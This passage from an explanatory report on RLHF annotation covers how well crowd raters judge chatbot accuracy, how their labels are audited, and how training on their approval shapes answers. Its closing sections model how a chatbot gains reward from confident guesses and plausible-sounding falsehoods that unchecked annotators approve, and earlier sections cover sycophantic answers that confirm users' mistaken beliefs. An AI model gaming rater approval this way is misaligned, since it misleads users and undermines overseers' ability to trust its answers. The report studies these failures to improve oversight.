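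In a more direct test, Sharma and colleagues compared answers that corrected a user's mistaken belief with well-written answers that confirmed it. People tended to prefer the correction, but they chose the convincing falsehood in a non-negligible share of cases. A reward model trained on their choices would therefore usually learn to favour the correction in such pairs. The risk of rewarding a falsehood is greatest when the annotator shares the user's mistaken belief, because the correction then looks wrong.

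*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a later analysis, found a smaller and less consistent effect across the same Anthropic dataset and two others, one of them from Chatbot Arena. It took into account whether the user's claim was valid. The winning answers were somewhat more validating on average, but often both answers were equally validating. The largest differences often appeared where agreeing with the user was appropriate. An annotator who prefers "yes, you're right" to a needless objection is doing the job well, but an analysis that ignores whether the user was right would count that as a preference for flattery. The effect also varied with the subject and the method of collecting judgements, so changing the task may reduce it.

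### Asking which answer is better, or whether it is true

The simplest difference is the question annotators are asked. Annotators asked which answer is better must decide how much accuracy matters compared with everything else, and they may not give it the weight a developer expects.

In *Fool Me, Fool Me*, Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) showed each of 71 Mechanical Turk workers five pairs of ChatGPT answers about events too recent for the model to know. In each pair, one answer acknowledged that the model might not know, and the other confidently stated something false. The workers preferred the false answer in 69.6% of comparisons, even though the instructions had told them which kind of answer was false.

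In another version, 80 workers also had to say whether a sentence in their chosen answer was true, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They still preferred the false answer 68.3% of the time. The same requirement had more effect in a related pair of experiments, where workers chose between an ordinary answer and a copy with its true and false statements marked. The share who preferred the unmarked answer fell from 60% to 51%.

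These workers were not deceived, so the result is about how people interpret "prefer". It probably understates how much they care about truth, because the choice had no consequences, the whole task took about three minutes, and neither answer gave the user the information they had asked for. Participants also rated accuracy as more important than confidence, and some commented that they trusted ChatGPT more when it admitted ignorance. Still, many commercial annotation tasks are just as quick and have just as little at stake for the worker.

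A developer therefore cannot leave annotators to decide how much truth should count. The instructions could, for example, require them to rank an answer with a serious factual error below one without. But instructions can also make a model too cautious, as InstructGPT's hedging on easy questions showed.

Alternatively, the developer can ask about truth separately. This should help most when annotators have the relevant knowledge but the original question lets them ignore it, as with the football fans in Simmons and colleagues' study. If annotators lack the knowledge, they can't gain it from a better question. Steyvers and colleagues asked only about correctness, and longer explanations still misled people.

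Raters asked a separate question about truth may not judge it independently either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included texts a model had written for a different request. The crowd correctly marked these as irrelevant but also marked more factual errors in them, although the instructions said to judge facts in absolute terms. The researchers suspect that people's first impression of the whole text influences their answers to specific questions. If so, a clear and friendly answer would look more accurate than it is. One way to limit this is to have different people judge truth and overall quality, and to show those judging truth only the claim.

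Comparing two answers also doesn't show whether either is correct. If both give the wrong year for the Bosphorus Bridge, one of them still wins. Search Arena let voters choose "both are bad", which solves this problem for the errors they notice. A true-or-false verdict on each answer solves it more generally and lets the developer calculate a false positive rate.

### Judging the whole answer or one sentence

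Even a direct question about truth is ambiguous when an answer contains many claims. Suppose each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others. An answer with 20 claims has about a 36% chance of being entirely correct ($0.95^{20}$). An annotator asked whether such an answer is accurate could reasonably say yes, because nearly all of its claims are correct, or no, because it probably contains a mistake.

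Researchers who evaluate summaries usually want *faithful* to mean that the source document supports every sentence in the summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow this rule. They used four collections, totalling about 22,000 summaries, in which people had given each whole summary a single verdict. Five open-weight language models then judged every sentence separately.

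The researchers combined the sentence verdicts in two ways. The strict method takes the minimum, so one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. The lenient method takes the average. A three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0 under the strict method and 0.67 under the lenient one. If people apply the strict method, their labels should correlate better with the minimum than with the average.

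In two of the four collections, human labels correlated better with the average than with the minimum for all five models. In the largest collection, for example, the correlation using the biggest model's verdicts was 0.47 with the average and 0.39 with the minimum. In the other two collections, the average correlated better for three of the five models. Zhang and colleagues call this tendency *averaging bias*.

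The models' own mistakes could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm changes the minimum much more than the average. The researchers therefore labelled 492 sentences by hand and concluded that the models made too few mistakes to explain the result. They also reread a sample of summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence, though not always the same one. Of the 78 sentences that every model had flagged, 61 were unsupported, so the human labels contain real errors regardless of what the correlations mean.

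But the annotators may not have been averaging. Suppose they apply the strict rule but notice each unsupported sentence only half the time. They would then accept 50% of summaries with one such sentence, 25% of those with two and 12.5% of those with three. Their labels would become less favourable as errors increased, much as they would with averaging. The distinction matters because annotators who tolerate small errors need clearer instructions, while those who overlook errors need shorter texts or more time.

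Annotators of summaries can compare each sentence with a source document. Chatbot users often have no such document, so errors are probably easier to overlook. Forgiving or overlooking errors also favours long answers. If the aim is to avoid falsehoods, an answer with five correct claims and no mistakes should beat one with 19 correct claims and one mistake. But an annotator who forgives or misses the mistake sees only that the second answer is much fuller. In the Bosphorus example, everything answer B says about the engineers and the ceremony may be true, which makes the wrong year easier to accept.

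Asking about one sentence at a time keeps raters from overlooking a false sentence among correct ones. However, it requires more judgements, and raters can still overlook a false claim within a sentence that is otherwise correct. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on the separate claims within sentences, human labels again followed the average more closely than the minimum. Sentences can also lose their meaning out of context. In one collection, more than half the sampled sentences were fragments or too unclear for the researchers to judge.

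Checking an answer claim by claim can miss faults in the answer as a whole. Every sentence in an answer about a drug may be true while the answer omits a dangerous interaction. A list of verdicts also counts a wrong dose the same as a misspelt manufacturer unless the developer weights them differently. A sensible design would therefore collect true-or-false verdicts on individual claims and a separate judgement of what is missing before asking raters which of the two complete answers they prefer.

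### News panels and feedback collection side by side

Because of these differences, results from news panels, in which a few lay raters came close to matching a professional, may not apply to chatbot feedback. The table compares a typical news panel with two kinds of chatbot feedback, paid comparisons like those used for InstructGPT and public votes like those used in Search Arena.

| | News fact-checking panel | Paid comparison of answers | Public votes on answers |
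|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | Is this accurate or misleading? | Which answer is better? | Which answer do you prefer? |
| Raters per item | Often dozens, whose ratings are averaged | Often one | One |
| Who picks the items | Researchers or a platform | The developer | The voter, who writes the question |
| Source cues | The publisher's name, if shown | Usually only the text itself | Links in the answer; model names hidden |
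| Outside coverage of the claim | Often other reports of the same event | Varies by claim; nobody has reviewed the answer itself | Varies by claim; linked pages may help |
| Does the author adapt to the raters? | Not to the panel's scores | Yes, through training | Yes, if developers train on the votes |

The number of raters is the easiest difference to correct. But adding raters would not remove a preference that most of them share, such as a liking for long answers, so changing the question they are asked may help more.

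Miroyan and colleagues emphasise that letting voters write their own questions has an advantage, because only the voter knows what they wanted. But it is a serious handicap for judging truth. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so voters tend to be unable to answer the question themselves. When voters do hold a view, they can favour an answer because it agrees with them. A news panel judges stories that someone else selected, and some of its members may happen to know the subject.

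The lack of a publisher's name probably matters less than it seems, because showing it improved the judgements of Allen and colleagues' crowds only slightly. But without a name, people judging chatbots rely more on tone, length and citations. The chatbot controls these cues, whereas a disreputable website can't easily give itself the reputation of a respected newspaper.

Outside sources help more with some news stories and chatbot answers than with others. A widely shared news story may already have attracted corrections and competing reports, which a rater can find by searching for the event. No journalist will have examined a mistake that a chatbot made for one user a minute ago. But many claims in chatbot answers concern settled matters, such as the opening date of a bridge, which are easier to look up than an event from this morning. Searches about a chatbot's answer may also be less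 likely to mislead the rater, because a network of unreliable websites is unlikely to have repeated its exact wording. Specialised claims are difficult to check in both news stories and chatbot answers.

The difference in the last row of the table is the hardest to correct by redesigning the task. Publishers of false stories also learn what attracts readers, but a story is finished before the panel sees it, and the panel's scores don't normally reach its author. Developers collect feedback to change the model that wrote the answers. If annotators accept confident answers too readily, training can make the model give more confident answers, so an accuracy rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for its successor.

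## Checking the judgements when there is no answer key

Developers who train on annotators' judgements rarely have reference labels for more than a few items. They can audit the rest by comparing an annotator's answers with other annotators' answers, with the annotator's own earlier answers, or with experts' answers. The first two are much cheaper, so a developer would normally run them first.

### Agreement beyond chance

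Two people who label claims at random will still agree on many of them. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in the same proportions they actually used. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The InstructGPT contractors agreed on 72.6% of comparisons and would have agreed on about 50% by chance, so their kappa was about 0.45.

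Suppose two annotators judge 100 claims. Both accept 75, both reject 15, and they split on the other 10, with each accepting five that the other rejects. Each has accepted 80 claims, so they would agree by chance on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$. Their kappa is $(0.90 - 0.68)/0.32 \approx 0.69$, which many researchers would call substantial. Now suppose 20 of the 75 claims they both accepted are false but plausible. Kappa is still 0.69, because the formula uses only the annotators' labels. If the only other false claims are the 15 that both rejected, each annotator has accepted 20 of the 35 false claims, a false positive rate of 57%.

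Agreement puts limits on accuracy. Exactly one annotator is right on each of the ten disputed claims, and they could both be right or both be wrong on all the others, so their average accuracy could be anywhere from 5% to 95%. Low agreement on a true-or-false question therefore proves that something is wrong, such as careless work or unclear instructions, but high agreement proves very little about accuracy.

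Kappa can also be alarmingly low when annotators agree on most claims. If the same two annotators both accept 90 claims and disagree on ten, five in each direction, they still agree 90% of the time, but chance agreement rises to 90.5% and kappa drops to about −0.05. This matters for chatbot answers because most claims in them are true and annotators will accept nearly all of them. A developer should report raw agreement and the share of claims accepted alongside kappa.

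### Test questions with known answers

Developers often mix in *test questions*, items whose answers they already know, and drop annotators who get too many wrong. This works well against people who aren't trying. Someone who guesses on ten true-or-false test questions has about a 5% chance of getting eight or more right.

Test questions are less useful for estimating how accurate the remaining annotators are. A developer can only write one if somebody has established the answer, and will usually choose clear cases to avoid dismissing honest workers over a debatable label. Test questions are therefore easier to check than the unlabelled claims. Suppose annotators get 90% of test questions right. If they do equally well on 80% of the real items, but get only 35% right on the other 20% because those items are misleading, their accuracy on the real items is 79%, and the developer could not detect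 the 11-point gap from the test scores.

Specialists could write harder test questions, including some plausible falsehoods. These questions would give a better estimate, but they would be a poor basis for dismissing annotators, since most conscientious ones would fail them too.

Attention checks, which ask people to do something trivial such as selecting "disagree" on a particular line, have also become weaker. Xu and Malkin (2026) point out in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that language models can pass typical attention and comprehension checks, arguably better than people can.

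### Asking the same person twice

A developer can also show annotators an item they have already judged. Someone who guesses on true-or-false claims will change their answer about half the time. Repeating a comparison with the two answers swapped exposes people who always choose the one on the left.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Both used scales of about 100 points, and the researchers counted a person's scores for two very similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

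In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same friendly greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the 44 inconsistent pairs with identical exchanges by likely cause. They classed 25 as *non-attitudes*, a term from survey research for answers given without having an opinion. Another 14 looked like opinions formed on the spot. For example, when asked to rate a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, an annotator gave it 87 and then 54. A reader could see that answer as either balanced or evasive.

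In PluriHarms the inconsistent share was 35.7%, but that figure is too high because the researchers judged that in four of the seven prompt pairs behind it, one prompt was more harmful than the other. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words.

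These inconsistencies also affected the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful, which flipped for 18.6% of prompts when Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

The consistent annotators were not necessarily right. A person who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, and anyone who scores near the top of the scale has little room to vary, so some of the link between consistency and high harm scores could come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators by consistency produces a better reward model. They found that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted it, so screening at recruitment is unlikely to remove it.

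Both datasets measure opinions of quality or harm, which can reasonably shift a little. On questions of fact, the main weakness of repeated items is that a mistaken belief can be as stable as a correct one. An annotator who wrongly believes that the first Bosphorus bridge opened in 1957 will say so every time.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

If several people have labelled each item, a developer can try to estimate how reliable each person is from the labels alone. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method in 1979. *DAiSEE* (2016) used it to combine labels of people's engagement in video clips, and describes it as a loop. The developer estimates the correct labels, uses them to estimate each annotator's error rate, uses the error rates to improve the labels, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates settle.

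Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each judge ten claims as true or false. They all agree on three. Ana disagrees with the other two on one claim, Ben on two, and Cara on four. The loop starts by treating the majority answer to each claim as correct. By that standard, Ana is right on nine claims, Ben on eight and Cara on six.

The developer then uses these scores to weight the votes. A vote from someone who is right 90% of the time, like Ana, supports an answer at odds of 9 to 1. Ben's vote counts for 4 to 1 and Cara's for 1.5 to 1, and when people agree, their odds are multiplied. On the claim where Ana stood alone, her 9 is set against $4 \times 1.5 = 6$ for the other two, so by this method her answer has a probability of $9/15$, or 60%, of being correct. The majority answer is still the more probable one on the other nine claims. The developer then scores everyone again, giving each label credit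 equal to its new probability of being correct. Ana stays at about 89%, while Ben falls to 76% and Cara to 50%.

The full method keeps a table called a *confusion matrix* for each annotator, rather than a single accuracy. The table records how often the annotator gives each label when each answer is correct, so the method can distinguish someone who accepts too many claims from someone who rejects too many. It can also use annotators who are nearly always wrong, because reversing the answers of someone who is right 10% of the time makes them as informative as the answers of someone who is right 90% of the time.

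*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) tested Dawid and Skene's method on simulated annotators who missed correct matches more often than they accepted wrong ones. With three annotators per item, the method recovered 88.1% of the true labels, compared with 79.4% for a majority vote. Its lead was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points when error rates did not depend on the correct answer and no annotator did worse than chance.

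But such simulations contain no claims that fool everyone. As *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains, the model assumes that annotators' answers are independent once we know the true label, and shared error breaks that assumption. Suppose five people judge 100 claims. Four of them get 80 right and all accept the same 20 plausible falsehoods, while the fifth gets all 100 right. The majority answer matches the four on every claim, so the first round scores them at 100% and the fifth annotator at 80%, the reverse of their true scores. The next round gives the fifth annotator even less weight, and the labels never change. A developer who removed the annotator with the lowest estimated score would lose the only one who could spot the falsehoods.

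The engineer would be outvoted even if the formula used everyone's true accuracy. When four people who are each right 80% of the time agree, their combined odds are $4^4 = 256$ to 1, because the formula treats their answers as independent evidence. An engineer who was right 99% of the time would have odds of only 99 to 1. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls the method "a popularity contest for labels". The method finds annotators who are careless in different ways, but not a mistake that most of them share.

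### Surprisingly popular answers

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) proposed a method that can select an informed minority's answer over the majority's. Each person answers the question and predicts how others will answer. The method then picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose 65% of respondents answer "yes" when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the average prediction is that 75% will. "No" then gets 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 25%. Under this method, the answer that is more popular than predicted wins, so the result is "no", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg.

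This works because people who know the capital is Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong, while people who think it is Philadelphia expect nearly everyone to agree with them. Both groups therefore predict a lot of "yes" votes, and the actual number is lower than they predict.

Prelec and colleagues also show why confidence ratings can't do the same job, even if people reason perfectly. In their example, respondents know how the votes would split if each answer were true, but they don't know which one is. Each person's own hunch is their only private evidence. The researchers chose the numbers so that two questions get exactly the same votes and the same confidence but have opposite answers:

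| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" votes if the answer were yes | 95% | 67% |
| "Yes" votes if the answer were no | 67% | 17% |
| Actual "yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of people who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of people who vote no | 83% | 83% |
| "Yes" votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| "Yes" votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
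| Correct answer | No | Yes |

No rule based only on the votes and confidence ratings could get both questions right, because those rows are identical for the two questions. The predictions differ, with both groups overestimating the number of "yes" votes for Philadelphia and underestimating it for Columbia.

The researchers tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions for which they recorded confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence and 22.2% fewer than choosing the answer with the highest average confidence, though the last difference could be due to chance.

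The gains varied a lot by subject. Errors fell by 48% on state capitals but by only 14% on general knowledge, in the only study that used Mechanical Turk workers. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the questions in that study, compared with 22% in the other studies. Predictions that close to an even split rarely overturn a majority. This is a concern for using the method with crowd workers, because some people may find it hard to predict others' answers and put down something near 50%, which makes the method behave more like an ordinary vote.

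The method also needs a minority who know the answer or have evidence that others lack. If no annotator has any idea when a bridge opened, none has a special reason to expect the crowd to be wrong, and comparing votes with predictions can't reveal the date. A false belief can also be surprisingly popular. If 20% of annotators believe a medical rumour and people expect only 10% to believe it, the method picks the rumour over the answer that 80% of annotators gave.

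Later tests are mostly less impressive. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, applied it to events that had not happened yet:

| Events and respondents | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular answer |
|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games, all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| The same games, students who did best on a football quiz | 59.0% | 60.2% |
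| 110 US election races, all respondents | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| The same races, respondents who did best on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| The same races, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 465 basketball games, mostly keen fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The gains are small and appear mainly among people whose knowledge the researchers had tested. Future events are a hard case, since nobody knows the result the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Still, the pattern suggests using the method where some annotators are likely to be well informed, and not for specialised claims that nearly all of them would have to guess about.

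The method also doesn't transfer easily to other kinds of voter or task. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that it did no better than a majority vote when the voters were language models. In ranking tasks, there are too many possible orders for annotators to predict how popular each will be. Four chatbot answers can be ordered in 24 ways, and nine in 362,880. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) deals with this by asking people to rank and predict only part of the list.

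### Paying for honest reports

*Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the surprisingly popular method assumes people answer honestly. An annotator who wanted a particular answer to win could predict very few votes for it, making its actual support look surprisingly high.

Paying annotators to agree with each other doesn't solve the problem, because it can reward them for lying. Suppose annotators call 30% of all claims false. One of them thinks a particular claim is false, and from experience expects 40% of the others to think so too. She would then expect to match another annotator 40% of the time if she answered honestly and 60% of the time if she called the claim true, so she would expect to earn more by lying.

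*Peer prediction* changes the payment so that honesty pays better. It rewards an annotator for a report that helps predict what another annotator will report. In the version that Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, the payment is

$$\log P(\text{other's report} \mid \text{your report}) - \log P(\text{other's report})$$

A match on an unusual answer earns more than a match on a common one. In the example, "false" from one annotator raises the chance of "false" from another from 30% to 40%, while "true" lowers it to about 26%. An annotator who honestly reports "false" earns $\log(0.40/0.30) = 0.29$ when the other person says "false" and $\log(0.60/0.70) = -0.15$ when they say "true", which averages about $+0.02$. If the same annotator called the claim true instead, they would earn about $-0.03$ on average. The developer can add a fixed fee so that nobody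 loses money.

If all participants have the same background beliefs about how answers are distributed, honest reporting is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by lying as long as the others are honest. Qiu and colleagues restate a proof that no other equilibrium gives participants a higher reward. They call the assumption of shared beliefs unrealistic and show that a large and varied pool of participants can approximately replace it.

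There are other equilibria, though. If everyone accepts every claim without reading it, no report helps predict any other, so everyone earns zero. One person who starts reading carefully can't earn more. If everyone swaps "true" and "false", the reports predict each other as well as honest ones do and pay the same.

A shared shortcut is more worrying in practice. Suppose annotators all accept the longer half of the answers and reject the rest, whether or not they agreed to. Each report then predicts the others perfectly and earns $\log 2 = 0.69$ per item, many times what honest judgement earned in the example. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it covers only people who report their own belief or some disguised version of it. Peer prediction is therefore safest when annotators can't communicate and the items have no obvious feature they could use instead of judgement.

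Honest reports can be wrong. Under peer prediction, an annotator who believes the wrong 1957 claim about the bridge still does best by reporting it. The method can get a knowledgeable annotator to disagree with the crowd, but it can't make the other annotators better informed.

Prelec's earlier *Bayesian truth serum* uses similar reasoning without requiring the developer to know the probabilities in advance. It pays people for accurate predictions of the vote and for choosing answers that turn out more common than predicted.

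### Annotators who want to change the result

Some annotators misreport because they care about what the model learns. Suppose five people score an answer 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, for an average of 50. The person who gave 60 can raise the average to 58 by reporting 100. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove that existing RLHF methods are vulnerable to such misreporting, and that even one strategic annotator can push the model arbitrarily far from what would be best for the group.

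Taking the median would stop the trick in this example, because the median would stay at 50 whether the last person reported 60 or 100. The researchers propose a cautious method based on medians that makes honest reporting close to the best strategy for annotators, given enough annotators and suitable data. But they also prove that, in the worst case, any method that fully prevents manipulation performs $k$ times worse than the best possible one, where $k$ is the number of annotators. This result doesn't establish how often annotators try to steer a model or how much performance is lost in practice by stopping them.

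Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, an article for the news site 404 Media, quotes a contractor for various AI companies who says they either choose answers at random or deliberately pick the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of others were rating too.

Annotators who answer at random or are reliably wrong are fairly easy to catch. Those who answer at random fail test questions, and Dawid and Skene's method can detect those who are reliably wrong. An annotator who works honestly on most items and lies only about one company or one political issue is much harder to find. Test questions on that subject might help, if the annotator doesn't recognise them as tests.

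### Annotators who ask an AI

A more common problem is annotators who use a chatbot to do the work. Cox reports that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI have fired several for using AI, and one contractor said that many people in a group of thousands had been caught. People who review contractors' work are instructed not to use AI detection tools, on the grounds that these are unreliable. Instead, they look for an overall pattern of signs such as repetitive wording and very fast work.

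The best recent measurement of crowdworkers' AI use comes from surveys, not from answer rating. Xu and Malkin ran short surveys about drones and privacy with 250 Americans in July and August 2025, and recorded their typing, pasting and switching between browser tabs. They estimated that under 10% of participants from Prolific used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% of those from Mechanical Turk. They couldn't confirm who had used AI, and their definition includes people who only wanted help with grammar, but the difference between the platforms is too large for that to matter much. Many studies of lay judgement on news stories used Mechanical Turk workers before ChatGPT existed, so a developer who recruits there today can't assume the same results.

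Asking people not to use AI may be enough on some platforms. Xu and Malkin found no AI use among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use it, although use there was already low. On Mechanical Turk they blocked copying and pasting, and the answers got worse.

Researchers who hire crowd workers often don't know how much AI use they are missing. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 100 who had used crowdsourcing to collect written answers, 44 had noticed answers written by AI. The share was higher among the most experienced, which suggests that some of the others had missed it. Nine respondents admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

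All of this evidence concerns written answers. AI use could be rarer among annotators who only click on the better of two replies, because clicking is so quick, or it could be much harder to detect, because they leave no text to inspect.

Whether workers' secret use of AI lowers accuracy depends on the claim. On a specialised question, a current model is more likely to be right than a lay person, so labels copied from a chatbot might be more accurate on average. But people who ask the same chatbot will make the same mistakes. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 14 had seen very similar answers from different workers.

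Like annotators who always choose the longer answer, a minority of copiers can decide a majority vote. Suppose a share $s$ of a large crowd copies one chatbot, while the rest judge independently and are right with probability $p$. When the chatbot is wrong about a true-or-false claim, the majority is right only if

$$(1 - s)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the independent annotators are right 70% of the time, then once about 29% of the crowd copies the chatbot's answers, the majority vote repeats all its mistakes. If the answers being rated come from the same model or a closely related one, the model is largely grading itself.

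The cheaper audits tend to favour annotators who copy from chatbots. These annotators agree with each other, which raises kappa, and they do well on test questions. Dawid and Skene's method rates them as the most reliable people in the crowd, and peer prediction pays them more than honest annotators. To detect copying, developers can look for unusual speed and pasted text, or plant a few items on which current chatbots are known to give the same wrong answer. An annotator who repeats several of those errors may well have copied them, although some people will make the same mistakes unaided.

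### Auditing a random sample with experts

An expert audit measures accuracy more directly, by having specialists check a random sample of finished items. If the annotators were right on a share $p$ of $n$ items, the 95% confidence interval is approximately

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 items and 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, so the true figure probably lies between 72% and 88%. Halving the margin takes 400 items. The size of the whole dataset hardly matters, so a sample of 100 gives about the same precision for a million labels as for ten thousand.

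The false positive rate is harder to estimate precisely, because only the false claims count towards it. If 20 of the 100 sampled claims are false and annotators accepted ten of them, the estimate is 50%, give or take 22 points. A developer who cares most about falsehoods that get through could instead estimate the share of accepted claims that are false, by sampling only from claims that annotators accepted. If experts find that ten out of 100 accepted claims are false, the true share is probably between about 4% and 16%.

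The sample has to be random within whatever group the developer chooses. Sending experts only the items on which annotators disagreed, because those look doubtful, leaves out every plausible falsehood that annotators accepted unanimously.

Experts should also work without seeing the crowd's verdict or the source of the answer, since the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study who knew the source gave GPT-3's answers lower scores. It helps to ask experts for the document that supports each verdict, because the document can help settle disputes and because experts, too, can be tempted to ask a chatbot.

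Expert labels also contain mistakes. If annotators are right on 80% of true-or-false claims and experts on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on only 74% ($0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1$), so using agreement with experts as the measure understates the annotators' accuracy. It can also overstate their accuracy if experts and annotators believe the same falsehood. Having two experts independently label some of the same items shows how often they disagree, but not what they both get wrong.

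Cost limits how much of this anyone can do. Unell and colleagues put an oncologist's time at up to $500 an hour. At that rate, checking 100 items for 15 minutes each would cost $12,500. That is affordable for one audit of a large dataset, but not for every subject and every new version of a model. Developers could save money by running the cheap checks on everything and having experts check mainly the subjects where a mistake would do most harm, plus a small random sample from everywhere else.

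Besides accepting or rejecting a batch of labels, a developer could use audit results to adjust how a reward model learns from them. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* proposes changing the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well an annotator can be expected to judge each comparison. In a test with unreliable annotators, the adjusted reward model gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. An audit broken down by subject could supply the reliability estimates this method needs.

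## Training on the judgements and the reward for plausible falsehoods

An audit measures how well annotators judge a chatbot's current answers. Training on those judgements changes the answers, because the chatbot learns to give more of what annotators approve. A simple calculation shows when this training favours a confident guess over an admission of ignorance.

### When a guess earns more than an admission

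Suppose annotators check a share $v$ of the claims they rate, and approve a checked claim only if it is true. They approve an unchecked claim with probability 0.8 if it sounds confident. If the chatbot admits it is unsure, they approve with probability 0.5. These numbers are invented, but workers in Bar-Or Nirman and colleagues' study did choose a confident falsehood over an admission of ignorance about 70% of the time.

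Now take questions on which the chatbot's best guess is right 30% of the time. The average approval for guessing is

$$0.3v + 0.8(1 - v) = 0.8 - 0.5v$$

This is more than 0.5 until $v$ reaches 60%, so guessing pays unless annotators check at least three claims in five.

| Share of claims checked | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Guess that is right 30% of the time | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
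| 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

A correct answer always receives a reward $v$ higher than a wrong one. If annotators check nothing, the two rewards are equal, and training does not make the chatbot more accurate.

The 60% threshold depends on the other numbers. Write $a$ for the approval of unchecked confident claims, $h$ for the approval of admissions and $q$ for the chance that the guess is right. As long as $q$ is below $h$, guessing pays while

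$$v < \frac{a - h}{a - q}$$

The threshold is 43% for a wild guess that is right 10% of the time and 86% for a guess that is right 45% of the time. A guess that is right more than half the time earns more than admitting ignorance, however much annotators check. Rewarding such guesses may be fine for trivia questions but not for drug doses.

The chatbot can raise its approval by being right more often or by making unchecked claims more plausible. Ten more points of accuracy add $0.1v$ to its average approval, and ten more points of plausibility add $0.1(1-v)$. When annotators check a fifth of claims, a gain in plausibility adds four times as much approval as an equal gain in accuracy. Plausibility is probably also easier to learn, since the chatbot can sound confident without knowing anything about bridges. As training makes the answers more plausible, annotators need to check a larger share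 of claims. If the approval of unchecked claims rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the threshold rises from 60% to 69%, so a developer whose annotators check 65% of claims would be safe at the start of training but not at the end.

The penalty for drifting from the starting point slows this process but doesn't reverse it. At the optimum of the RLHF objective, training has multiplied the odds of one behaviour over another by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in their rewards and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With a fifth of claims checked, guessing earns 0.2 more reward than admitting ignorance. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the odds of guessing rise by a factor of $e^2 \approx 7.4$, so a chatbot that guessed half the time before training guesses 88% of the time after it.

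A developer could tell annotators to approve admissions of ignorance more often. If they approved 70% of them, guessing would no longer win more approval than admitting ignorance once annotators checked 20% of claims. But if annotators checked 60% of claims, the same approval rate would teach the chatbot to withhold answers that are right 60% of the time, because annotators would approve those answers only 68% of the time. InstructGPT's hedging on easy questions may have come from a similar instruction.

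### Why more annotators don't change this

The calculation uses average approval, which is the same whether one person or fifty rate each answer. With $v$ at 20%, a guess receives an average approval of 0.70 either way. A crowd gives a more precise estimate of that average, so the reward model learns more reliably to reward guessing.

A majority vote can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which claims each annotator checks. Suppose all annotators check the same claims, because some are easy to look up and the rest are not. A large crowd then approves every unchecked confident claim, since 80% of its members do, and the threshold rises from 60% to 71%. If each annotator instead checks a random selection of claims, some of the crowd will have checked any given falsehood. Once each annotator checks more than 37.5% of claims, fewer than half the crowd approve a wrong guess, and the reward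 no longer favours guessing. So a majority vote can help with claims that annotators could check but often don't, but it makes things worse on claims that none of them can check.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

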